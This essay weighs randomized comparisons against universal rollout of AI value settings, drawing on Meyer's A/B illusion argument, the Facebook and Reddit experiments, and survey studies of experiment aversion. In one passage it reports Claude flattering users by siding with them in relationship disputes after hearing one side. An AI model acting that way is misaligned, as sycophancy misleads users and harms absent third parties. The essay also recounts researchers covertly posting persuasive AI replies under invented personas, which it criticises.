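# Whether giving everyone an untested AI value setting is worse than a randomized comparison

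## The A/B illusion argument and the choice an AI developer faces

Companies that build AI assistants decide how the assistants handle moral matters, and mostly apply the same approach to every user. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her partner and asks whether she was right to be angry. The assistant can affirm her account, or question it by asking what he might have been thinking and whether she has left anything out. Affirming it may give her the courage to leave a man who treats her badly, but it may also reinforce a misunderstanding that a friend would have talked her out of. Questioning it has the opposite risks. Nobody yet knows which approach serves users better overall, and the choice affects many people. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

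The company could follow a hunch and give all its users an assistant with the same manner. It could also randomly assign users to one of two manners for a while, compare the results, and keep the better one. The second course tends to draw more anger because it looks like experimenting on people. The American bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks the anger is misplaced. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she called the mistake the *A/B illusion*, after the technology industry's term for such a comparison, the A/B test. She argues that imposing one untested policy on everyone is ethically no better than comparing two, and often worse. Her main examples were retirement letters, a dating site and a news feed. Her argument may hold for some of an assistant's settings and fail for others, such as how it behaves in a quarrel, where what counts as a good result is itself a moral question.

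### Value settings

A *value setting* is a choice that developers build into a model, through training or instructions, about how it handles moral matters, such as how readily it challenges a user or whose side it takes in a dispute. OpenAI publishes many of its choices in a document called the Model Spec. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should write the plan, and that opening the reply with ethical questions about tobacco is a violation. A reasonable person could defend the opposite rule. OpenAI also weighed warmth against honesty, and the Model Spec rules out white lies.

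Developers who write a rule for a model must also train the model to follow it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows what that involves in a case almost identical to the quarrel. Anthropic's researchers found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked them for *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm or flatter users without good reason. It flagged 9% of all these conversations but 25% of those about relationships. A common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the absent person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The researchers then collected the ways users push back against unwelcome answers and used them to build artificial relationship scenarios. The model produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded its conduct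 against the company's written constitution.

Developers can also change a setting by instruction, with standing text the model receives before the user's first message. Either way, the result usually goes to everyone. Giving all users one value setting at once is *universal deployment*. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI told users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that ChatGPT should help a person think through the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it, and that new behavior for such decisions was coming.

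### What random assignment adds to watching

Anthropic's next model showed half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor on relationship guidance, but the company said it could not tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, since many things change between one model and the next. More importantly, Anthropic could not tell from transcripts alone whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

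The same gap appears in an example from *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, a newspaper article by Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris. They imagine a chief executive who worries that her employees save too little for retirement. She suspects that a letter telling them how many people their age make the maximum contribution would nudge them to save more, so she sends it to everyone. If savings rise, the letter may have worked, or the economy may have improved. If savings fall, the letter may have failed, or it may have prevented a larger fall. She could not tell these explanations apart by watching savings for longer.

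In a *randomized comparison*, the executive assigns employees by chance to the old packet or the new one and then compares what the two groups save. Each alternative is an *arm* of the comparison, and what she measures, here savings, is the *outcome measure*. Because chance alone decides who gets which packet, the groups start out alike on average in income, thrift and everything else, even things nobody recorded. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines the resulting benefit as the ability to attribute a later difference to the treatment rather than to differences that were there beforehand. Luck can still produce a gap between small groups, so the groups have to be large. The case for randomizing is, if anything, stronger with an AI assistant. If family quarrels get worse in the month after a release, the cause may be the new setting or, if that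 month is December, the holidays.

### The argument, premise by premise

Meyer's main argument in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* is that if it would be acceptable to give everyone letter A, even on a hunch, and equally acceptable to give everyone letter B, then nobody should be outraged by flipping a coin between them to learn which one helps. She attaches conditions to this argument that amount to four premises, though she does not number them.

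1. *The developer will impose some setting anyway.* This is false if the developer could leave the matter alone or let each user decide.
2. *Nobody knows either setting to be worse, and neither is unacceptable in itself.* This is false if good evidence already favors one of them, or if it would be wrong to give one of them to anybody.
3. *The comparison adds no burden.* This is false if people in the comparison bear a cost or risk that they would not bear if everyone simply got A or everyone got B.
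4. *The comparison yields knowledge that guides the later choice.* This is false if it measures the wrong thing, is too small to show a difference, or has results that the developer will ignore.

The conclusion is that a randomized comparison is ethically no worse than universal deployment of an untested setting, and often better. The "no worse" claim, if it follows at all, follows from premises 2 and 3. The "better" claim also needs premise 4. Without premise 1, the comparison might still be better than universal deployment but wrong to run, because an even better option was available.

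Premise 1 seems true for an assistant already on the market. A model that answers must answer in some way, and declining to comment on the quarrel is one such way. But it does not follow that everyone must get the same kind of answer.

Meyer applies premise 2 more strictly than her critics sometimes acknowledge. Her example is a social network that adjusts its feed to tilt an election. She allows that measuring the effect might be better than guessing at it if those were the only options, but the company can also stop, which is the right choice. The same reasoning presumably applies to some value settings. For example, a developer wondering whether an assistant should secretly steer users toward one political party should not compare two ways of doing it.

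Premise 3 matters more than it seems to, because "A for all is fine and B for all is fine" does not always imply "half and half is fine." Everyone can safely drive on the left, or everyone on the right, but assigning each driver a side by coin flip would cause fatal crashes. This is a case of *interference*, meaning that one person's assignment affects other people's outcomes. Retirement letters mostly avoid interference, though colleagues might compare letters. It might occur when two partners take the same quarrel to two assistants with different settings.

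Meyer argues that lack of consent is not an extra burden of a randomized comparison, because nobody consents to the unknown effects of universal deployment either. She adds that in some comparisons, advance notice would distort the behavior under study. She accepts missing consent only where asking for it would ruin the results, not where asking is merely inconvenient. She also requires that the risk be low and that the people who bear it come from the population that stands to gain from the answer.

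Unequal treatment is a harder case. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, points out that random assignment often gives people in different arms different benefits. But Transfer Project's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* presents the argument that where informed people disagree about which policy is best, no participant is worse off in advance, so nobody is treated unfairly. That seems right, within limits. Some users will turn out to have had the worse advice, but universal deployment of the worse setting would have given it to all of them, and there is little value in that kind of equality.

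Premise 4 puts a duty on the developer, though Meyer does not demand that a company always adopt the arm that did better. If it keeps the arm that did worse, she thinks it must sometimes at least publish the results so that users can decide whether to stay.

### An ethical claim and a psychological one

The phrase "A/B illusion" combines the ethical claim above with a psychological one. The psychological claim is that people dwell on risk, uncertainty and the experimenter's power when a company compares A with B, but overlook all of these when it simply imposes A. Meyer calls the result a "moral-cognitive mistake", a psychological diagnosis that already includes an ethical judgment.

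Either claim could be true without the other. People might object more to comparisons and be right to, for example because premise 3 fails in the cases they have in mind. Or they might have no such tendency, and releasing an untested setting to a billion people would still be no easier to defend. In 2015 Meyer's evidence was mainly the public anger over a Facebook experiment the year before, and she conceded that she and Chabris had no data on whether employees would really resent the retirement letters. Researchers have since run surveys, but these can test only the psychological claim.

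### Equipoise, or who has to be unsure

The phrase "nobody knows" in Premise 2 needs to be more precise, because the people who design a comparison nearly always have a favorite. Doctors faced this problem long ago and addressed it with the concept of *equipoise*. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) took the term from Charles Fried. Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of, so it seems they may randomize patients only if they are truly unsure which arm is better.

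Benjamin Freedman saw that the usual reading of this rule made ethical trials almost impossible. If equipoise means that the investigator finds the evidence exactly balanced, a hunch ends it, and so do the results from the first pair of patients. He called that version theoretical equipoise and proposed to replace it with *clinical equipoise*, an honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment to prefer. An investigator who strongly favors B, and would even want it for her own family, can still run the trial ethically as long as colleagues she considers competent favor A. Freedman also required that the trial be designed so that a successful result could reasonably be expected to settle the dispute. This condition is close to premise 4, and a company that runs a two-week test too small to persuade anybody would fail it.

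Governments, like software companies, are not doctors, so *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) bases equipoise for public policy on governments' duty to secure certain goods for their residents as a matter of justice. Under its principle of *policy equipoise*, a government may run or authorize a randomized trial of a justice-related policy only if, for each arm, either the arm is known to be better than the best proven policy that the government could fairly and affordably sustain, or experts reasonably disagree about which of the two is better. Suppose neither of two flattering AI settings is known to be worse than the other, but good evidence shows that a third, less flattering setting serves people better. Under this principle, a trial comparing only the first two would be wrong.

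Douglas MacKay's own example shows that one premise can be easier to defend than another. In 2010 New York City tested Homebase, a program that helps households at risk of homelessness keep their homes. Of the 415 households that agreed to take part, the city randomly assigned 208 to receive the services and 207 to receive nothing. Critics challenged premise 2, objecting that the program already worked. They had some evidence, since shelter entries had risen more slowly in six districts with the program than in six similar districts without it. The city had a stronger case on premise 3, because it could not afford to serve every eligible household and the trial did not raise the number it turned away. MacKay left the final verdict open.

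Scholars disagree about whether equipoise applies outside medicine. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine* argues that policy has no true equivalent of clinical equipoise. Picchio, in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*, grants that the clinical concept transfers badly to economics but defends MacKay's version. That version doesn't cover private companies, because it rests on the duties of governments. For them, the broad definition in London (2020), *Equipoise*, is more useful: uncertainty about the relative merits of a set of interventions. Applied to value settings, equipoise is real uncertainty, among those competent to judge, about which arm is better. It is unclear who is competent to judge how an assistant should treat a quarrel, and medicine offers little help with that question.

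### Usability outcomes and moral outcomes

"Better" also has to mean something a developer can count. *Usability outcomes* concern whether people can use and like a product, such as whether the woman in the quarrel finishes the conversation and whether she comes back next week. *Moral outcomes* concern whether the effect on her and on others is good or right. Examples are whether her partner, who never used the assistant, gets a fair hearing, and whether the conversation changes what she cares about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns.

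Companies find the usability outcomes far easier to collect. OpenAI checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the theory that they come back to what is useful. It also said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment. But people could plausibly keep returning to an assistant because it always takes their side.

Better measurement solves only part of this. Suppose a comparison finds that more couples are still together a month later when the assistant questions the user's account. Many people would call that a success, but a counselor who works with victims of domestic abuse might want to know whether any of those users had stayed with an abuser. The comparison can show how many couples stayed together, but not whether that was the right outcome to measure. OpenAI concedes that models often work where there is "no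 one morally correct answer" that everybody accepts, and MacKay admits a similar difficulty for governments, since people reasonably disagree about what justice demands. Still, outcomes don't divide neatly into morally contested and neutral ones. Even Meyer's letters carry a value judgment, because saving more for retirement is bad for an employee with expensive debts, and some moral outcomes, such as fewer users being talked into cruelty, are about as uncontroversial as anything a company measures.

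### The options that the contrast leaves out

A randomized comparison looks good next to universal deployment partly because only those two options are being considered. Meyer herself says that there are others.

The developer can keep the present setting. This exposes nobody to a new risk, although that setting may be an earlier hunch that nobody tested.

An AI developer can run a small test before release, as drug companies must. Meyer thinks this is probably a good idea for some kinds of innovation and cites thalidomide, a drug whose harms showed the danger of release at scale. But she notes that somebody still has to go first, that volunteers in a controlled setting may not behave like ordinary users, and that a short trial can miss slow or subtle harm.

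A *staged rollout* releases the change to growing shares of users, perhaps one in a hundred and then one in ten, which limits the damage from a bad setting. It is also a randomized comparison if the developer picks the early users at random. If the early users are enthusiasts who signed up, any difference between them and other users may come from who they are rather than from the setting.

Finally, a developer can let users choose. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users can change. For example, a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one. Letting users choose respects people who know what they want, but the developer must still pick a default, and the partner in the quarrel has no say in which assistant the woman chooses.

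No developer can run a trial of every change, and Meyer does not ask for that. But she thinks digital companies have less excuse than most for skipping trials, because their comparisons tend to be quick and cheap.

### Untested, not randomized, not reviewed

People who complain about a release often confuse three faults. "Untested" means nobody examined the setting's effects beforehand. "Not randomized" means somebody may have examined the effects, but without the random assignment that would show what caused them. "Not reviewed" means nobody independent of the team judged whether the plan was acceptable.

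A developer can commit any one of these without the others. Anthropic tested its change to relationship advice by giving the new models real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic and grading their responses, but it did not randomly assign users. Ordinary A/B tests of social media messages do randomize, but *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in them rarely know they are taking part and have no research protections, though the risk is usually minimal. *Tailored to you* (2026), a small controlled study of how personalized models affect what users disclose and whether they take advice, was approved by an internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics.

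Even when a value setting has been tested, it matters what the test measured. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an evaluation suite that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, so a model could score perfectly on a rule that is bad for people.

Meyer supports review of experiments. She holds that when experimenters do not ask people for consent, it becomes more important that somebody with less at stake examines the plan, and she wants boards to include outsiders and people who are not scientists. She doubts that boards stop determined wrongdoers, and she knows that they sometimes block good research. She would prefer to design corporate boards by setting up several kinds, testing them against one another and against having no board, and keeping what works, though she did not expect anyone to try this.

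## Facebook in 2014 and Reddit in 2025: experiments without consent

Meyer developed her argument after the public anger over an experiment that Facebook ran in January 2012. The experiment became widely known in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his co-authors came from Cornell University. They wanted to know whether moods spread among friends just from reading one another's posts.

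### What Facebook changed

Most users' friends post more than anyone can read, so Facebook's software chooses what appears in the News Feed, the site's main page. It normally showed about 300 of 1,500 available items, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment*. For one week, the researchers changed this selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English.

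Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time users in one group loaded the feed, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Another group had negative posts hidden in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts picked at random. Users could still see the hidden posts on their friends' own pages, and private messages still arrived.

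The researchers measured the words that users went on to write. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the size conventionally called small. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words overall.

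Kramer and his co-authors argued that such effects still matter on a site of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning applies to the risk to users. The study also measured mood by counting words in posts, which may not reflect how people felt. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may keep her good news to herself without feeling any worse.

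The reaction was fierce. Hallinan and colleagues (2019), who studied it, quote a Twitter complaint that Facebook was "LITERALLY playing with users' emotions". Much of the criticism concerned consent. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent, though the journalist Katy Waldman found only a vague mention of research in the fine print. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company had no duty to follow American rules for research on people, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and of letting people opt out. Facebook later apologized and promised to revise its internal reviews.

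### Meyer's defense of Facebook

Meyer begins by noting that Facebook was already choosing what people saw in their ordinary feeds, and that any choice could affect their moods. Nobody had consented to those effects, because nobody knew what they were.

She also points out that academics had studied the question for years and reached opposite conclusions. Some thought friends' cheerful posts made readers feel worse about their own lives. Others blamed gloomy posts, thought the effect depended on the reader's personality, or suspected there was no real effect. The remedy depends on which theory is right, and only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to find out. Telling users beforehand would have biased the result.

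Facebook could either experiment or keep running a feed that might be hurting people. Meyer sees at least a presumptive case that running it without testing would have exploited users. In an interview for Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she added that Facebook's launch had changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their well-being, and that nobody had demanded a federal investigation of that. She also said that users in the experiment saw essentially what they would have seen anyway over a reasonable period.

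In a *Nature* article that 28 more ethicists signed, she and five others mostly defended the experiment but said the researchers should have sought ethics review voluntarily and told the users afterwards.

Premise 1 holds up because Facebook had to select posts somehow, and premise 2 does because informed people did disagree about which posts did harm. Premise 3 is weaker. "What they would have seen anyway" is a poor description of a week in which a user lost nine tenths of her friends' positive posts, though it is a good one if she lost only a tenth. Removing fewer posts would have been easier to defend, but the effect would have been harder to detect.

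*Privacy and A/B Experiments*, by the computer scientist Edward Felten (2015), identifies another burden that Meyer's argument leaves out. A company that only watches Alice may notice that she tends to be sad when her friend Bob is. If it randomly changes what she sees of Bob's mood, it begins to learn whether his sadness causes hers, and therefore how easy she is to manipulate. She cannot find out that the company knows this. Felten thought Facebook had learned very little about any single user, which seems right for a one-week test with such small effects.

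An AI developer could learn more. If it varied an assistant's manner from one conversation to the next and kept the records, it would gradually find out which users give way under pressure. The developer could avoid most of this by assigning each user to an arm only once and keeping only the average results for each arm.

Felten also rejects the common excuse that the company changes its algorithm all the time, so such a test is just one more change. He says that a chef who often cuts things with a knife isn't entitled to cut up anything he likes. This objection doesn't defeat Meyer's argument, which depends on whether the particular A and the particular B would each be acceptable for everyone.

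### OkCupid and Pearson

The answer to that question differs between two other cases that drew similar complaints. The dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm had predicted the opposite. In its defense, if the algorithm was worthless, the false scores did no more harm than the true ones, and a test was a good way to find out whether it worked. But a site that told all its badly matched users that they suited each other would be lying to them, so premise 2 fails. Facebook left out true posts, whereas OkCupid told people something its own algorithm contradicted.

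Pearson, an education company, drew criticism in 2018 for adding encouraging messages to some students' learning software but not others', without telling the students. Probably no one would have objected if every student had seen the messages, or if none had. This case fits the four premises about as well as the retirement letters do.

### The secret test on Reddit

r/changemyview is a forum on the website Reddit with almost four million members. They post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. They described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

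Chance assigned each post to one of three arms:

- In the generic arm, the language model saw only the post.
- In the personalized arm, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- In the community arm, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

In every arm, the system produced 16 candidate replies, a model chose the best one, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

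Some replies were written under invented personas. The forum's volunteer moderators listed several in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including a rape survivor, a counselor for abuse victims, a Black critic of Black Lives Matter, and a patient whom a hospital abroad had treated poorly. The researchers' instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, barred the model from lying about facts but allowed it to make up a persona. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the researchers had also falsely told the model used to profile users that those users had given informed consent.

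The researchers started with 34 accounts, but shadow bans hid 21 of them from other members within two weeks, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

The draft's main claim was that AI persuaded people three to six times as often as humans did. The personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community ones 9%, against 3% for ordinary human replies. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI replies. They randomized only among the three kinds of AI reply, and in that comparison profiling people made almost no difference. They also had to drop more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because the posters later deleted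 them. And a delta means that somebody's mind changed, whether or not the new opinion was better.

### What the ethics committee, the moderators and Reddit did

The university's ethics committee saw the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project. It called the Reddit study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went on to break the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values, which the committee had seen, to personalized ones without consulting it.

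In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would coordinate with online communities before future studies. But the committee had no power to stop publication, and the university considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

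The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in late April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical", said that all the accounts had been banned, and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and later apologized. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reported that the university then said the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so the responsibility lay with the researchers.

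### Why Meyer's argument does not cover the Reddit test

Premise 1 fails because nobody was about to fill r/changemyview with AI personas. Without the experiment, these accounts would have posted no AI replies, and nobody needed the replies that its three arms produced.

The researchers' best answer was that they had to study unsuspecting people because a hostile propagandist's targets would be unsuspecting too. This is a good reason to want the knowledge. But the researchers were testing what a propagandist might do, not a policy they were going to impose anyway, and their replies added to any hostile ones.

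Premise 3 fails because the researchers burdened people in every arm with a hidden AI and invented lives, and in one arm with profiling as well. Even if the study required hiding the AI, it did not obviously require a fictional rape survivor. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that the fake trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from qualifying as low-risk research. She admitted that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that persona.

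Some of the burden fell on people who never received a reply. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. This is why Hurst would have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before running a study there.

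A developer that compares two manners for its assistant is in a different position, at least if its users know they are talking to an AI. It has to choose some manner, and it doesn't have to lie to anyone. Critics who also object to that comparison need reasons that don't depend on what went wrong on Reddit. Three such reasons come up repeatedly, and they are easier to judge with an example.

Suppose two strangers, Ruth and Tom, each promised their own aging mother that she would never have to live in a care home. Both are now exhausted and ask the same company's assistant whether it would be wrong to break the promise. By chance, Ruth gets a version that dwells on the promise and asks what else she has tried, while Tom gets one that dwells on his health and asks what his mother would want for him.

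### "Research requires consent, even if a product change does not"

James Grimmelmann, a law professor, told Waldman that exposing people to something that changes their psychological state is experimentation and requires informed consent. He later argued in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that scientific experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. He noted that academics who ran similar experiments at a university would typically need both consent and oversight.

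His test covers too much. A new ranking formula or a warmer assistant also changes people's psychological state, and by that standard Facebook needed informed consent to launch the News Feed. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* made a similar complaint about his reading of the law, arguing that it would put very basic product changes at legal risk. Meyer also cites the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics. Beauchamp came to think that the report's distinction between research and ordinary practice overprotects research subjects and underprotects patients.

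Hurst offers a better reason for treating research differently. People who take part in a study, she says, are providing a service. A company that gives Ruth a new assistant is trying to serve her, but a company that assigns her one in order to learn something is also taking her help, and people normally ask first. This would explain why a comparison might need consent when a release does not. But the difference shrinks because developers also study what happens after a release, when they take the same help from Ruth and learn less from it.

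Felten's position, that the need for consent rises with the risk, is probably the most workable. A company can test shades of blue on a web page without asking, but a test that could incite ethnic violence would be wrong even if every participant agreed. In between, a company may sometimes infer consent from people's use of the service, but only if they actually know about the tests and are free to leave. Many users meet neither condition. Where asking the participants would spoil the results, he suggests asking a separate random sample whether they would agree. If 95% say yes, the case for going ahead is stronger, but the experiment will still include some people who would have refused, and nobody will know who they are.

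Moral advice to exhausted carers ranks well above shades of blue on this scale. But the developer could seek consent without telling Ruth exactly what it is testing. It could ask users in general terms whether they accept that chance may affect how the assistant discusses personal dilemmas, and explain the details afterwards. Misinformation researchers sometimes do something similar, describing a study as one about news in general. Some users would decline, and those who agreed might not be typical. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't ruin the comparison. Meyer excuses missing consent only when asking would ruin the comparison, so her argument does little to justify running this test in secret.

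### "The subjects are only a means to knowledge"

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. Meyer agrees that experimenters have done this. In her best-known example, the Tuskegee study, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. In such cases, she says, researchers chose vulnerable people who, like others in their position, were unlikely ever to benefit from the results.

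She replies that in a good A/B test the risk falls on the group that will benefit, because the test studies how the company's own product affects its users. She cites Riot Games, which ran randomized experiments on *League of Legends* players to find out what reduces harassment. The players did not give informed consent to each test, but they were also the people who suffered from the harassment.

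Facebook's experiment fits this description only partly. Kramer said that the company wanted to investigate the worry that friends' happy posts leave people feeling left out, which is a question about users' welfare. But in the published paper, he and his co-authors described the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. The law professor Ryan Calo warned Meyer about this kind of ambiguity, since some firms experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer excludes such tests from her defense, but outsiders often cannot tell what a test is for, which is a good argument for independent review.

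Whether the developer wrongs Ruth and Tom depends on what it measures. It is treating them as people whose lives matter if it wants to know which manner helps carers reach decisions they still endorse a year later, and will adopt that manner for everyone. If it counts renewed subscriptions, it is using their distress to learn how to earn more. Releasing one setting to everyone in the hope of more subscriptions would use them in much the same way, so the comparison is not the source of the wrong.

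Even with the better measure, the results will probably help other families rather than Ruth. Employees choose their retirement savings again every year, so those who got the worse letter can benefit from the results. Ruth will probably make her decision about the home only once, before the developer knows which assistant was better. Her mother, who has the most at stake, never used the assistant. Neither point shows that the developer used Ruth *merely* as a means, because the advice was still an honest attempt to help her. But she gets less in return than Meyer's examples suggest, which is another reason to ask her first.

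### "Chance is an unfair reason to treat people differently"

Ruth and Tom are in the same position but got different advice, and it seems that some difference between them ought to explain this. Equipoise resolves much of this complaint, since neither of them is worse off in advance, but not all of it. People usually accept a lottery because something is scarce, as places in New York's Homebase program were. Software isn't scarce in that way, so the developer could give Ruth and Tom the same assistant tomorrow.

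The developer doesn't know which one to give them. Chance also already plays a large part in moral advice. The advice Ruth hears may depend on which friend picks up the phone. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question under the same setting can get different answers.

A harder version of the complaint applies to moral questions in particular. Someone who asks whether it would be wrong to break a promise wants to hear what the adviser has reason to believe. If Ruth learned that her assistant had stressed the promise because of a coin flip, she could reasonably feel that nobody had meant the advice.

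How serious this is depends on what varies between the arms. Suppose one assistant flatly told users that breaking the promise was wrong, and the other that it was fine. A developer in equipoise would believe neither, so both assistants would express confidence the developer lacked. Premise 2 then fails for much the same reason as it did with OkCupid's false scores. Giving everyone one of the flat verdicts would be no more honest, so the comparison is still no worse than universal deployment. But the developer should do neither, because an assistant that set out the considerations and admitted that thoughtful people disagree would be more honest.

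Other differences involve no such pretense. The arms might differ in how long the assistant questions Ruth before offering a view, or in whether it raises the promise or her health first. If she asked why she was treated differently from Tom, the developer could truthfully say that nobody knew which approach would help her more and that the developer was trying to find out.

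## Hospital checklists, drugs and driverless cars: whether people object more to the comparison

The anger over Facebook and Pearson came from people who cared enough to complain in public. We can learn little from it about what everyone else thought, or about whether people would have minded less if the companies had made the same changes for all their users. To find out, Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 survey studies with 5,873 participants, most of them US residents who answered online (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019).

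### Badges, posters and an experiment

In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters and thinks a checklist of safety precautions would help. Each person read one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, the director has the checklist printed on the back of doctors' ID badges. In the second, he hangs it as a poster in every room where doctors insert catheters. In the third, he runs an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Participants rated his decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

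The badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The gap between the badge and the experiment was 0.94 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The gap was smaller but still present when the team repeated the study. The team called this pattern, in which people rate a comparison as less appropriate than the average of the policies it compares, the *A/B effect*.

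Some participants also read that after a year the director would treat all patients in whichever way had the highest survival rate. This made almost no difference to their ratings, so people probably weren't assuming the experiment had a frivolous purpose.

The team found the effect in six of seven scenarios on other subjects, including driverless cars, retirement plans and help for poor families, but it was about half as large. In the seventh, about a basic income, people rated the comparison much as they rated the policies.

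People might have objected because they preferred the poster and didn't want any patient to miss out on it. The team therefore wrote a scenario that gave readers no reason to prefer either treatment. "Doctor Jones" gives all his patients with high blood pressure "drug A", gives them all "drug B", or assigns each of them to one of the two at random. The effect was as large as before, at 0.96 standard deviations.

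Another version tested whether people just dislike leaving treatment to chance. Jones now works in a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribe A, others prescribe B, and patients see whichever doctor is free. Which drug a patient gets therefore depends on chance, even if Jones prescribes A to everyone. The effect shrank by about a third, to 0.64. When the team repeated this version with mobile phone users, the effect was only 0.15, just short of statistical significance. Dislike of chance may explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

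Medical training made no obvious difference. The team gave the checklist and drug scenarios to clinicians at Geisinger, the Pennsylvania health system where Meyer worked, and found effects of 0.86 and 0.87. These clinicians did not object to evidence in general. In an earlier Geisinger survey, 98% of respondents, most of them clinicians, agreed that safe and effective care requires a health system that keeps learning from its own practice.

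When participants explained their ratings, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy. Yet no version mentioned consent, and every version imposed something untested. In the experiment group, 24% objected to experimenting on people or treating them like guinea pigs, compared with one person out of 791 in the policy group. Research may call for consent more often than ordinary practice does, but the size of the gap suggests that most people never thought about consent until they read the word "experiment".

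### Dairy and peanuts

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, thought the team had compared the wrong numbers, and used a restaurant example to explain why. Suppose that 30% of diners can't digest dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts. If the restaurant serves everyone a dairy dessert, 30% object, and the same share object if it serves everyone a peanut dessert. But if it runs an experiment that randomly gives each diner one or the other, both groups object, for a total of 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves.

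Average ratings can mislead in the same way. Suppose diners give a dessert 5 if they can eat it and 1 if they can't, and each dessert then averages 3.8. If each diner rates the experiment as low as whichever dessert they rated lower, the experiment averages only 2.6, which is a large A/B effect even though no one dislikes the comparison itself.

Dietvorst and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, counting a response as *experiment aversion* only if the person rated a comparison lower than their own least favorite of the policies being compared.

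Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one decision, so they couldn't know which policy each person liked less. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would rate their less-liked policy in seven of the nine scenarios. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario and measured the correlation between the two ratings. They then used that correlation to pair the original ratings of A with the original ratings of B, as if each pair had come from one person. The less-liked policy in these pairs averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48, so this comparison showed no experiment aversion. Assuming a somewhat stronger or weaker correlation barely changed the result.

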